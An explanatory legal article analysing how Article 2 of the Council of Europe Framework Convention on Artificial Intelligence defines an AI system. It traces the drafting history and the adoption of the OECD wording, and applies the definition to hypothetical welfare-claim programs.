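# How the Council of Europe AI Convention defines an "artificial intelligence system"

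## The treaty and the job its definition does

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its parties agree to keep activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. How much this commitment covers depends first on what counts as an "artificial intelligence system". The drafters took the definition in Article 2 almost unchanged from one the OECD had adopted on 8 November 2023.

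The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though the two are easily confused. It has 46 member states, including every EU country and some non-EU countries, such as the United Kingdom and Ukraine. It works on human rights and democracy, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, the Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only those that ratify them.

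In 2019, an ad hoc committee began examining whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 and negotiated the text, according to the Council of Europe's overview of the Convention. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry joined as observers. The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments make their decisions, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024.

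The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly high-income countries that issues policy standards, also took part in the negotiations. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI is not legally binding, but the Convention's drafters borrowed the definition in it and so made that definition part of treaty law.

### What Article 2 covers

The convention's official text (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an artificial intelligence system as "a machine-based system" that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the ..." that "may influence physical or virtual environments". It lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. A second sentence adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and in how far they adapt after deployment.

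The definition applies only for the purposes of the Convention. According to the Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the drafters did not intend to define "artificial intelligence" for every context.

The definition in Article 2 is best understood as the first of several tests that a case must pass before the Convention imposes any obligation. It does not depend on risk, which other articles address, so a program that suggests films and a program that scores asylum applications can both meet it.

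### From definition to duty

A city might train a model on old case files and use it to pick out welfare claims for investigation. The model would meet the definition in Article 2 because it works out a score from the details of each claim, and the score influences what officials do next.

The next test comes from Article 3(1), which limits the Convention to activities within the lifecycle of AI systems that have "the potential to interfere with" the three protected values. Nobody has to show that the model has already harmed a claimant. The model clearly has this potential because it processes personal data and may single out some groups more than others. A threat to one of the values is probably enough. Although the treaty joins them with "and", paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report uses "or", and it would be odd to require a threat to all three.

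The word "lifecycle" makes this test broad. The drafters wanted to cover every activity from design to retirement, whoever carries it out. The Explanatory Report gives eight examples, including data collection, fine-tuning an existing model, testing, supply and monitoring. The city's duties therefore begin before the model goes live.

The phrase about potential is slightly ambiguous because it could describe either the activities or the systems, and the Explanatory Report uses it both ways. The French version in the Council of Europe's (2024) bilingual text is no clearer, because the adjective *susceptibles* agrees equally well with either noun. The difference could matter in borderline cases. If a developer collects sensitive personal data without permission and uses it to build a harmless product, the activity threatens rights although the finished system does not. The aim of covering the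 whole lifecycle supports applying the phrase to activities, as does most of the commentary on Article 3.

A case must then escape the exclusions in Article 3(2) to (4), which differ in strength:

- **National security.** A Party (a state, or the EU, that has agreed to the Convention's obligations) need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests. It may still choose to, and the activities must in any case respect international law and the Party's own democratic institutions. Ordinary police work stays inside the treaty as long as national security is not at stake. So does a dual-use system, to the extent that somebody intends it for other purposes.
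- **National defence.** These matters fall outside altogether. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's own founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.
- **Research and development.** The Convention does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with the protected values. The shelter is partly temporary. Once a system becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply as well, on the account in the Explanatory Report.

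None of these exclusions applies to the city. If it had tested the model on real claimants before launch, the research exclusion would probably not have covered the test, because it could have affected people's benefits.

For a system that passes the earlier tests, Article 1(2) requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is, so a film recommender might need very little. Each Party makes that assessment for itself, and the Explanatory Report names the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses Parties should consider. Some articles add their own thresholds. For instance, the procedural safeguards in Article 15(1) apply where a system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". Article 16(4) also obliges Parties to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

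The order of the tests matters because the later ones can only exclude cases. If officials had instead written every rule in the city's program by hand, it would probably fall outside Article 2, since the Explanatory Report contrasts AI with simpler traditional software of roughly this kind. The question of harm would then never arise under the Convention, even if one mistaken rule cut off thousands of people. Those people would keep their rights under existing human rights law, which the Convention is not intended to enlarge. But they would lose what the treaty adds in practice, such as the requirement in Article 14 that they have enough information to contest a decision.

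There is a good reason to prefer a broad definition. If Article 2 covers too much, Parties can use Articles 1 and 3 to exclude some systems or lighten the duties. If it covers too little, a Party can fill the gap only by doing more than the treaty requires, which Article 22 permits. The argument is weakened, however, because applying Articles 1 and 3 depends largely on each Party's own judgement, and a government that finds a system useful may be slow to see its risks.

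A Party can also make the definition's boundary matter less in its domestic law. Article 1(2) allows it to use measures that apply whatever the technology, such as data protection or anti-discrimination law. A claimant who relies on such a law may never need to prove that the city's model is AI.

### Paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report

The drafters knew that Article 2 looks very broad when read alone. Paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report therefore states that the definition "must be read in light of" the provisions on systems with the potential to interfere with the protected values, the graduated approach of Article 1, and the contextual elements in individual articles. It singles out Article 4, on human rights, and Article 5, on democratic institutions and processes.

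Paragraph 25 is more naturally read as a warning against judging the Convention's reach from its definition alone. On this reading, the film recommender is an AI system, but the treaty imposes few or no obligations in respect of it. The paragraph could also be read as making risk part of the concept, so that a harmless program would not be an "artificial intelligence system" at all. But if Article 2 had already excluded harmless systems, the limit in Article 3(1) would have little effect.

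### Public authorities and private actors

Whether the Convention applies also depends on who is using the system. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so the city could not avoid the treaty by hiring a company to run its model. The Explanatory Report defines "public authority" broadly to include every level of government and private persons exercising official powers.

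For other private actors, such as a bank that scores loan applicants on its own account, Article 3(1)(b) gives Parties a looser duty to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. Each Party must declare whether it will meet this duty by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". The second option need not involve new legislation, and the Explanatory Report accepts administrative and even voluntary measures. A Party can change its declaration at any time.

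Both options are already in use, according to three declarations reproduced in the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The EU will also apply those chapters to private actors, but through its AI Act, which has its own definition of an AI system. The definition in Article 2 can therefore have quite different consequences for a company depending on where it operates.

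### Who can interpret the definition

The Convention gives no court final authority to interpret Article 2. The most detailed guide is the Explanatory Report, which states at the start that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation", although it may help readers understand the text.

The disclaimer matters little for paragraph 25, because the limits that paragraph refers to are in the treaty itself. It matters more for paragraph 24, which allows Parties to specify the definition further in domestic law, but "without limiting its scope". No article of the Convention states that condition explicitly. The nearest support is Article 34, which permits only one reservation, for federal states. A Party therefore cannot formally exempt itself from part of Article 2, but Article 34 does not settle how a Party may interpret the definition.

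The Conference of the Parties, a forum of the Parties' representatives, has the clearest mandate to clarify the definition's terms. Under Article 23(2)(c), it can make recommendations on interpretation, which could include suggested meanings for legal terms. These recommendations would not be binding, but the Explanatory Report describes them as a joint expression of opinion that Parties should take into account in good faith. If two Parties disagree about whether some class of software is AI, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They may take the matter to the Conference, but its role is only consultative.

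Changing the text of the definition would be harder, because an amendment under Article 28 takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. Article 2 also reproduces the OECD's wording without referring to the OECD, so a future revision of the OECD definition would not change the treaty.

The treaty's English and French texts are equally authentic, so an interpreter has to consider both. In the Council of Europe's bilingual edition, the French for "machine-based system" is *système automatisé*, literally "automated system", and the French for "infers" is *déduit*, which can also mean "deduces". A lawyer might try to base an argument on either French term. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes this difficult because it presumes that terms have the same meaning in each authentic text. If a real difference remains, the preferred meaning is the one that best reconciles the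 texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

### Status in December 2026

The Convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: fifteen Council of Europe member states, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. No EU country has signed in its own name.

Signing alone does not make anyone a Party. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from Cambridge University Press, reported that no state had ratified the treaty. The October list still showed no ratification by a state. The only ratification listed was by the EU, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

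Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three, so the Convention needs four more, including three from member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all four arrived in December 2026, the date would be 1 April 2027. The Conference of the Parties would then have twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure, so a recommendation from it on the meaning of Article 2 is probably not coming soon.

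## How the drafting committee came to adopt the OECD wording

The OECD text was the fourth definition put to the CAI. The first, in June 2022, resembled the definition in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation. The next two departed from it, and the committee returned to the OECD's wording only in the last weeks of 2023, when the OECD had a new text.

The 2019 definition described a machine-based system that can, for objectives humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It added that AI systems operate with different levels of autonomy.

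Three programs help show what each draft would have covered. The first two, from the earlier city example, are the trained model that scores welfare claims and the alternative in which officials write every rule by hand. The third is an image generator that people use for amusement. The answers below follow the most natural reading of each draft, but some are open to argument.

| Draft | Trained model | Hand-written rules | Image generator |
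|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 6 January 2023 | Yes, subject to domestic law | Probably, subject to domestic law | Probably not |
| 7 July 2023 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 18 December 2023 (OECD wording) | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

### The zero draft and the first comments

The committee's Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, proposed the first text. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) described a machine-based system capable of "informing or autonomously generating outputs" from human or machine data, and of influencing its surroundings. It gave the same three examples of outputs as the OECD (predictions, recommendations and decisions) but left out the OECD's reference to human-defined objectives.

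A program that applies hand-written rules to a welfare claim easily fits this description, because it takes in data and produces a decision that affects somebody. It is less clear whether the image generator fits, because a picture is unlike any of the examples, though the words "such as" left the list open.

The breadth of the definition mattered more in 2022 than it does now. Article 4 of the zero draft applied the treaty to every AI system throughout its life and exempted only national defence. The test of potential interference, now in Article 3(1), did not yet exist, so the definition was the main way to keep ordinary software out of the treaty.

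In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Microsoft asked for a clearer focus on machine learning and other AI techniques, so that the treaty would not cover conventional software. It also recommended building on the basic concepts of the OECD definition. In comments on a separate article about public bodies, it warned that the duties could extend to mundane functions inside email services and Excel spreadsheets.

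Microsoft's two requests did not fit together very well. Borrowing from the OECD's 2019 definition would have brought the treaty into line with other instruments without necessarily making it narrower, because that definition had no clear test to separate AI from conventional software. A hand-written program can also make decisions for objectives humans have set.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, welcomed the broad definition. It argued that a definition based on the characteristics of systems would stay relevant longer than one that named particular techniques. But ALLAI's own alternative might have covered less. It described systems that decide on actions after analysing their environment and that adapt by studying the effects of their earlier actions. If a system had to do both, the definition would have excluded a model that stays fixed after training.

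Other comments concerned the treaty's relationship with other law. Malta asked for coherence among the AI instruments that different bodies were drafting. The Istanbul Bar Association doubted that an international convention should define terms such as "artificial intelligence system" and preferred to leave the definitions to national rules.

### Human intelligence as the test

The Chair's next text abandoned the OECD model. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) spoke of an "algorithmic system", a term that the Council of Europe had already used in a 2020 recommendation on human rights. To count as AI, such a system had to meet three conditions:

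- It used "computational methods derived from statistics or other mathematical techniques".
- It carried out functions "commonly associated with" human intelligence, or that would otherwise require it.
- It assisted or replaced the judgment of human decision-makers in carrying out those functions.

The draft then gave thirteen examples of functions, from prediction and planning to translation and problem-solving.

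The first condition excluded very little, because almost any program uses some mathematical technique. The second depended on what people associate with human intelligence, which changes as machines take over more tasks. Arithmetic once required a human mind, but few people would now call a pocket calculator AI.

The draft's list of functions included generating text, sound and images, but its third condition required the system to assist or replace a decision-maker's judgment. Someone who makes pictures for fun is not obviously a decision-maker, so an image generator used this way seems to fail that condition.

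The definition also created a legal problem because it applied to a system "as defined herein and in the domestic law of each Party". If this meant that a system had to satisfy both definitions, a government could have reduced its treaty obligations by adopting a narrow definition in its own law. Even if it did not, the same program could have counted as AI in one country and ordinary software in another. The reference to domestic law partly met what the Istanbul Bar Association had wanted, but no published document connects the two.

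The states on the committee had not endorsed this definition. According to the Council of Europe's report of the January session, *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), Schneider told delegates that the revised draft reflected comments from all delegations, including observers. The committee accepted the draft as a basis for work, but this did not commit anyone to its substance.

At the same session, the committee confirmed that only potential Parties could sit in the Drafting Group, the smaller body that worked on the text. Several civil society observers had asked at least to watch the group's meetings, and four member states supported closer observation, but the committee kept to its earlier decision. The observers could still speak in the plenary and submit written proposals.

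Some of them also campaigned in public. On 4 July 2023, ECNL, which represents international NGOs on the committee, published *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, which announced a joint civil society statement in favour of a broad scope and definition. ECNL added that observers had made a similar appeal before the negotiations began in January. Their other main demand was that the treaty contain no blanket exemption for national defence or national security.

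### The working draft of July 2023

Three days after that statement, the Chair issued a third definition. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the references to an algorithmic system and mathematical techniques, but dropped the list of functions and the references to human intelligence and domestic law. A system now qualified if it generated text, sound, images or other content, or if it "either assists or replaces human decision-making".

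This clearly brought the image generator within the definition. The change was probably a response to a discussion a month earlier. According to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023), some of the points delegations raised included the need to take account of recent technologies such as large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. At the same meeting, the committee asked the Chair to prepare the new draft. Neither document explains the new wording, so the connection is an inference.

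The alternative condition, about decisions, was very broad. A spreadsheet that averages exam marks would meet it, because it uses mathematics and assists a human decision, and so would the city's program of hand-written rules. But the July draft also introduced the test of potential interference, so the spreadsheet could count as AI without being subject to any obligation.

A second sentence, which is not in the final Article 2, allowed the Conference of the Parties to interpret the definition in light of new technology. An asterisk in the July draft marked the article as a proposal by the Chair that the committee had not yet discussed.

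In September, the International Chamber of Commerce warned in its *ICC comments on the Council of Europe draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the definition could be read too broadly, because many algorithmic systems that people would not normally call AI also aid human decisions. The Chamber asked the drafters to consider aligning the definition with those of the OECD, the UN, the International Organization for Standardization and the US standards agency NIST.

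The Chamber proposed a replacement that was almost word for word the OECD's 2019 definition. Like Microsoft's request a year earlier, this probably would not have solved the problem. The 2019 text covers hand-written decision rules about as easily as the July draft did, and it does not mention generated content. The Chamber also wanted the Conference of the Parties to be able to revise the definition, a much larger power than interpreting it, partly because the Chamber expected the OECD and other bodies to change their own definitions soon.

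### A new OECD text

The OECD had been revising its definition since November 2022, when it began a series of expert sessions. Its Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed on new wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council, where member governments take decisions, adopted it on 8 November. The OECD changed the definition before a wider revision of its Recommendation in 2024, partly to help other bodies align their definitions with its own.

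CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reproduced the new text. Unlike the 2019 version, the new text allowed objectives to be explicit or implicit, did not require humans to define them, and described a system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. It also added "content" to the list of outputs, replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, and added adaptiveness after deployment to the existing reference to autonomy.

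Two of these changes directly addressed the CAI's difficulties. The word "content" covered generative AI, which the Chair had been trying to include in his own wording since January. The word "infers" could help separate AI from software that only follows rules written by people, although how well it does so depends on what inference means.

### Autumn 2023

The definition was still open when the CAI met again from 24 to 26 October, eight days after the OECD's committee had reached agreement. The Council of Europe's report *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) mentions proposals to add features such as "autonomy" and "uncertainty", and a question about whether the treaty needed further definitions. Both OECD texts already included autonomy but not uncertainty. The Drafting Group planned an informal online meeting for 14 November and possibly another for 22 November.

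By the next plenary, in early December, the OECD text was official. The Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that Karine Perset of the OECD presented it to the committee. That report dates the OECD's adoption of the text to early December, a month after it happened. Delegations still suggested improvements to the treaty's definition. They pointed to the risk of diminished human agency and control, and asked that the wording not be "excessively anthropomorphic".

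Judging by this last complaint, the delegates may already have had the OECD wording in front of them, perhaps because the Drafting Group had inserted it in November or earlier that week. Little in the July definition could be called anthropomorphic, whereas the OECD's machine that "infers" and has "implicit objectives" sounds more like a person. This is only a guess, because the report does not quote the text under discussion.

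The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which appeared on 18 December, moved the definition to Article 2 and followed the OECD text closely. The definition had no square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed words, and the draft no longer contained a rival version. Article 2 included none of the December suggestions about human control. Article 3, on scope, by contrast, offered three options for private actors and research and four for national security. Delegations had not given their final consent to any of the draft.

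The committee had also dropped its other definitions. The zero draft had defined five terms, including "lifecycle" and an AI "provider", "user" and "subject", and Microsoft had asked for a sixth, "deployer". In December delegates were still discussing whether to define "lifecycle", but the next draft defined only an AI system.

### Why the committee chose it

Neither the October nor the December report records a decision to adopt the OECD wording or attributes a position on the definition to the EU, the United States or any other delegation. These omissions reflect the committee's confidentiality rules. At a session in February 2023, Schneider criticised recent leaks of particular delegations' positions. He argued that negotiators need to be able to speak without being quoted in public, and the Secretariat raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential", according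 to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023).

In paragraph 23, the Explanatory Report explains the choice by citing the high quality of the work by the OECD and its experts and the need for closer international co-operation on AI. It adds that shared terminology helps to harmonise AI governance worldwide and lets states implement different instruments coherently in their domestic law. A country subject to several sets of AI rules would otherwise have to work with a different concept of AI for each.

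These reasons already appear in the draft commentary that went to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly in March 2024, so they were not a later justification. But they do not fully explain the timing. An OECD definition had existed since 2019, and the committee had started close to it before moving away. Respect for the OECD's expertise and a wish for common terms would have supported keeping that first version.

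Three other considerations probably mattered, though no published record confirms them. The new OECD text covered generative AI, while it was unclear whether the old one did. Many of the governments negotiating the convention had also accepted the new wording, or at least not blocked it, a few weeks earlier. The OECD Council works by consensus, and its members include the United States, Canada, Japan and most EU countries. Finally, the EU's new AI rules were expected to use the same definition, according to CR-online, so the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had its own reason to favour it.

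Third, the committee had to finish by mid-March 2024. It had not yet settled the larger disputes over private companies and national security, and using an existing definition left it with less to negotiate.

Adopting the OECD wording gave business and civil society each part of what they had asked for in the earlier debate. Business got alignment with the OECD and a better argument for excluding conventional software. Civil society got a definition that is still broad and names no techniques, but the committee did little to meet its objections to the exemptions for defence and national security.

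### The last edits

The December wording already differed from the OECD's in one respect, describing outputs that "may influence" environments rather than "can influence" them. The difference is slight, since both phrases describe a possibility and neither requires proof of an actual effect.

Article 2 still had the December wording in March 2024, when the committee finished its work and the Committee of Ministers sent the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Parliamentary Assembly. Later edits did not change which systems the definition covers. For the final treaty, the editors replaced "is" with "means", so that an AI system "means" a machine-based system. All three of the Chair's earlier definitions had used "means", the usual word in legal definitions, and "is" had probably come from the OECD's sentence. The editors also added a comma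 after "that" and removed one before "or decisions".

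## What each element of the definition means

The treaty does not explain the terms in Article 2. For more detail, the Explanatory Report refers readers to a memorandum that the OECD (2024) published on 5 March, days before the CAI finished its work. The drafters "took note" of the memorandum, which is weaker than adopting it. At the United Nations, the same phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of what the terms mean, but it does not bind any Party.

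According to paragraph 24 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters intended a broad definition and contrasted AI systems with simpler traditional software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". They wanted wording precise enough for legal certainty but abstract enough to remain applicable as technology changes, and they did not claim that its meaning was universal. In *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (2025), Hernández Ramos, then chair of the CAI, similarly calls the definition technologically neutral.

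### Three programs for welfare claims

Suppose the city from the earlier example is considering three programs to help its officials with welfare claims. The first is a checklist whose rules were all written by officials. For instance, it refuses a claim if the household's income is above the limit. The second is a logistic regression, a common statistical model, which estimates how likely a claim is to contain an error. The third, an assistant built on a language model, reads the claimant's letters, answers officials' questions and drafts a decision.

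The regression gives each fact about a claim a weight, adds the weighted facts to get a total z, and turns z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, the total might start at −3, with a recent change of address adding 1.2 and each late report of income adding 0.8. For a claimant who has recently moved and has reported late twice, z = −3 + 1.2 + 1.6 = −0.2, so p is about 0.45. A computer, not anyone at the city, set the weights by finding the ones that best fitted several thousand past cases.

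### Machines, objectives and input

The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials, explains that "machine-based" means AI systems are developed with and run on machines. This explanation comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Almost any computer program is machine-based, but a paper checklist is not. A regression model probably isn't either if a city prints its weights on a card for officials to add up by hand, even though a computer calculated the weights.

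A system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a summary of the memorandum, lists four kinds, which may overlap:

- The developer encodes an explicit objective directly, as in a simple classifier or a game-playing program.
- The objective is implicit in rules. A driving system might have a rule to stop at a red light, but nothing in the program states that the purpose is to obey the law or avoid accidents.
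- The objective is implicit in training data. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know what objectives the data contain.
- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance, as when a recommender system gradually learns what a user likes.

This element excludes very little, because people write nearly all programs for some purpose. The categories still help people spot problems. The regression's explicit objective is to fit past cases. If those cases record whom officials chose to investigate rather than who was overpaid, the model will also tend to reproduce the officials' suspicions.

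"Input" covers what goes into a system during development and what it receives in use. The OECD counts knowledge, rules and code that people supply as input, along with data, user prompts and search queries. The regression's input is the past cases during development and each new claim in use. The rules that officials write for the checklist are also input.

### Inferring how to generate outputs

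To infer usually means to draw a conclusion from known facts. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) points out that statisticians use "inference" for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, while machine learning engineers use it for applying a trained model to new data.

In the memorandum, the OECD starts with the engineers' meaning of inference, which is usually the step that turns a system's input into an output, mostly once the system is in use. In a separate note on the 2023 revision, it gives the example of a neural network that classifies the object in an image by passing the image's pixels through its calculations. But the OECD adds in the memorandum that "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the building phase, in which developers or algorithms derive a model from inputs or data.

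The regression shows why this extension is needed. Once built, the model only does the short calculation above. If an official had made up the same weights and typed them in, that program would give identical answers for every claimant. The two programs would differ only in where the weights came from. The wording of Article 2 supports considering that difference, because it refers to inferring *how* to generate outputs, and training determines the regression's method.

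The phase in which a system is used must also count, however. Engineers gave Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the rules of the game. As the OECD notes, those rules were enough for it to play legal moves but not good ones. It found good moves largely by reasoning during play about how the game might continue.

### Outputs and their influence

Article 2 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and the words "such as" leave the list open. In the memorandum, the OECD relates these outputs to different levels of human involvement, with predictions the least autonomous and decisions the most. A driver-assist system might predict that a shape in its camera image is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to apply the brakes itself. The OECD added "content" to its definition in 2023 but regards it as technically a subset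 of the other three.

The kind of output depends partly on how people use a program. The regression's figure of 45 per cent is a prediction. If the city uses it to choose files for investigation, it works as a recommendation, and if software suspends every claim above 40 per cent, each suspension is a decision. Article 2 treats all three alike. The difference may matter for safeguards, because the Explanatory Report calls for procedural protections, such as human review, where a system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights.

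The definition also requires an output that may influence a physical or virtual environment. The Council of Europe handbook describes an environment as a space that a system perceives through data or sensors and influences through actuators, the parts that act on it. Human behaviour can be part of the environment and a person can be an actuator, so a score that only appears on an official's screen can qualify.

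Having a person make the final decision does not take a system outside Article 2. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, civil servants manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but they had no information about why a score was high. According to the handbook, they tended to generalise about people of the same race or ethnicity and see them as fraudulent.

### Autonomy and adaptiveness

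The second sentence of Article 2 adds that AI systems vary in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The memorandum defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated tasks to it. Adaptiveness usually concerns machine learning systems that keep changing after their initial development, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to one person's voice.

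The sentence compares systems with one another and sets no minimum for either quality. The OECD replaced its earlier wording, which described systems as operating "with varying levels" of autonomy, because readers might have thought it meant that a single system's level changes over time. The OECD also describes adaptiveness as a feature of "an important group of AI systems", which implies that other AI systems lack it. The memorandum accepts that developers may train a system only once, so the city's regression qualifies even if its weights never change after that. Autonomy has no minimum either, but a program that infers anything must do at least some of the work without a person.

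Adaptiveness still matters to regulators. The OECD warns that later changes to a system can invalidate safety assurances given when it was deployed. If the city retrained its regression every month, a pre-launch bias test would be a poor guide to the version in use a year later. The OECD suggests building in automated tests that run as the system adapts, which would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

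AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions and often use other software, fit the definition easily. In the memorandum, a "decision" includes directing another entity to act, and the OECD recognises that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. *Agentic AI*, a paper by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations, concludes that agents meet every requirement of the AI Act's nearly identical definition.

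The Council of Europe has also examined agents under Convention 108, its data protection treaty. Isabel Barberá and Murielle Popa-Fabre wrote an expert report on how personal data moves through chatbots and agents, according to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*. That report does not settle the meaning of Article 2 of the AI Convention. If the city let its assistant request documents and stop payments by itself, the assistant would be more autonomous, but it was already an AI system.

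### How the three programs compare

The classification below is analysis, since no court or treaty body has ruled on programs like these under Article 2.

| Element | Checklist | Logistic regression | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objective | Implicit in officials' rules | Explicit: fit past cases | Largely implicit in training data |
| Input | Rules, then claims | Past cases, then new claims | Training text, then letters and questions |
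| Inference | Probably not | Yes, mainly in the building phase | Yes, in both phases |
| Output | Decision | Prediction | Content and recommendations |
| May influence an environment | Yes | Yes, through officials | Yes, through officials |
| Autonomy | Follows fixed steps | Limited | Greater, but officials decide |
| Adaptiveness | None | None unless retrained | Depends on later updates |
| AI system? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

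### Rules written by people

Inference is the only element of the definition that excludes the checklist. The contrast in paragraph 24 clearly supports excluding it, but the OECD memorandum makes this less certain. The OECD includes symbolic or knowledge-based systems, which may reason from human-written descriptions of the world. It also counts rules as input, allows developers to build models manually, and accepts objectives that are implicit in human-written rules. A lawyer could argue that the checklist is a small hand-built model and that the program "infers" a result each time it processes a claim.

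This argument probably goes too far. The red-light rule illustrates how an AI system can have an implicit objective, but that does not mean every program with such a rule is AI. The OECD's account of knowledge-based systems suggests that they do more than follow fixed steps. In a knowledge-based system for welfare, officials might enter legal principles and facts about a household, and the program would work out which of them combine to establish a right to payment. With the checklist, officials have already decided which answers lead to which results.

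On this reading, the two documents are compatible, because a system built on hand-written knowledge can be AI if the program does some of the reasoning. If they conflict, the Explanatory Report should carry more weight, because it is the commentary on this treaty and the drafters only took note of the memorandum.

The distinction is much harder to apply to large systems. Benefit law can contain hundreds of interacting provisions, and software that applies them may produce results no official foresaw, even though each step is an ordinary rule. It is unclear when applying such rules becomes reasoning. The OECD describes a continuum with "no clear red line" between AI and other software.

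The Council of Europe handbook is inconsistent on this point. It repeats the contrast with traditional software, but a footnote describes the automated calculation of Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, as "an AI system making benefit and welfare decisions". The footnote concerns *Johnson*, a case brought by claimants who sometimes received two months' wages in one assessment period because of when their paydays fell. The calculation followed a formula in regulations, so it was probably not AI on the reading above.

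A footnote in a non-binding handbook is weak evidence about Article 2, especially as its main subject is errors in welfare systems. The claimants in *Johnson* did not need the system to be classed as AI, because they won under ordinary public law on the ground that the effects of the calculation were irrational.

### Is "infers" too vague?

A broader objection is that the definition relies on inference alone to separate AI from ordinary software, and that the term is too vague for this purpose. Most of this criticism concerns the AI Act, but the Convention uses the same words for inference. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom Poretschkin and Naeven cite, considers inference decisive because conventional software may also meet the other elements.

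*The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, 2026) tested the EU wording on SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables, training determined the weights, and the model will not change in use. The paper found that several elements of the definition exclude few systems, while autonomy and inference decide whether a system qualifies but lack clear criteria. Inference matters even more under the Convention, because the Convention mentions autonomy only in its descriptive second sentence.

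Poretschkin and Naeven try to make the term more precise by grading systems according to how data shape the route from input to output:

- Level 0: people specify the whole route in advance, as in the checklist.
- Level 1: data set the numbers in a formula that people have chosen, as in ordinary logistic regression.
- Level 2: data also select among options that people have listed, such as which facts to include.
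- Level 3: data determine the structure itself, as when an algorithm builds a decision tree.
- Level 4: data also determine how the system represents its input, as in large language models.

The framework does not set the legal threshold, and it presents EU guidance as allowing more than one answer. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression falls within the AI Act's definition.

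The Convention's threshold is best placed at level 1. The OECD treats deriving a model from data as inference, gives simple classifiers as an example of systems with explicit objectives, and says its definition covers systems "ranging from simple to complex". The word "solely" in paragraph 24 also supports this placement, because people did not set the regression's weights. The threshold is less clear for knowledge-based systems, which the framework does not address.

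Even a clear threshold can be difficult to apply for people who didn't develop the system. Poretschkin and Naeven show a credit scorecard that adds 8 points for no late payments, subtracts 13 for one, and subtracts 29 for two or more. It looks like a checklist a bank manager might have written, so a regulator could classify it only by knowing how the developers arrived at the numbers and how much they left to human experts. A person refused a loan or a benefit will rarely have that information.

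Defenders of the definition can reply that it is deliberately broad because, as ALLAI argued during the drafting, a definition that names techniques becomes outdated sooner. The OECD also expects that people may need further criteria to narrow its definition in a particular context, and mentions decisions about public benefits as a use that may raise greater concerns. The Convention's later tests already supply such criteria.

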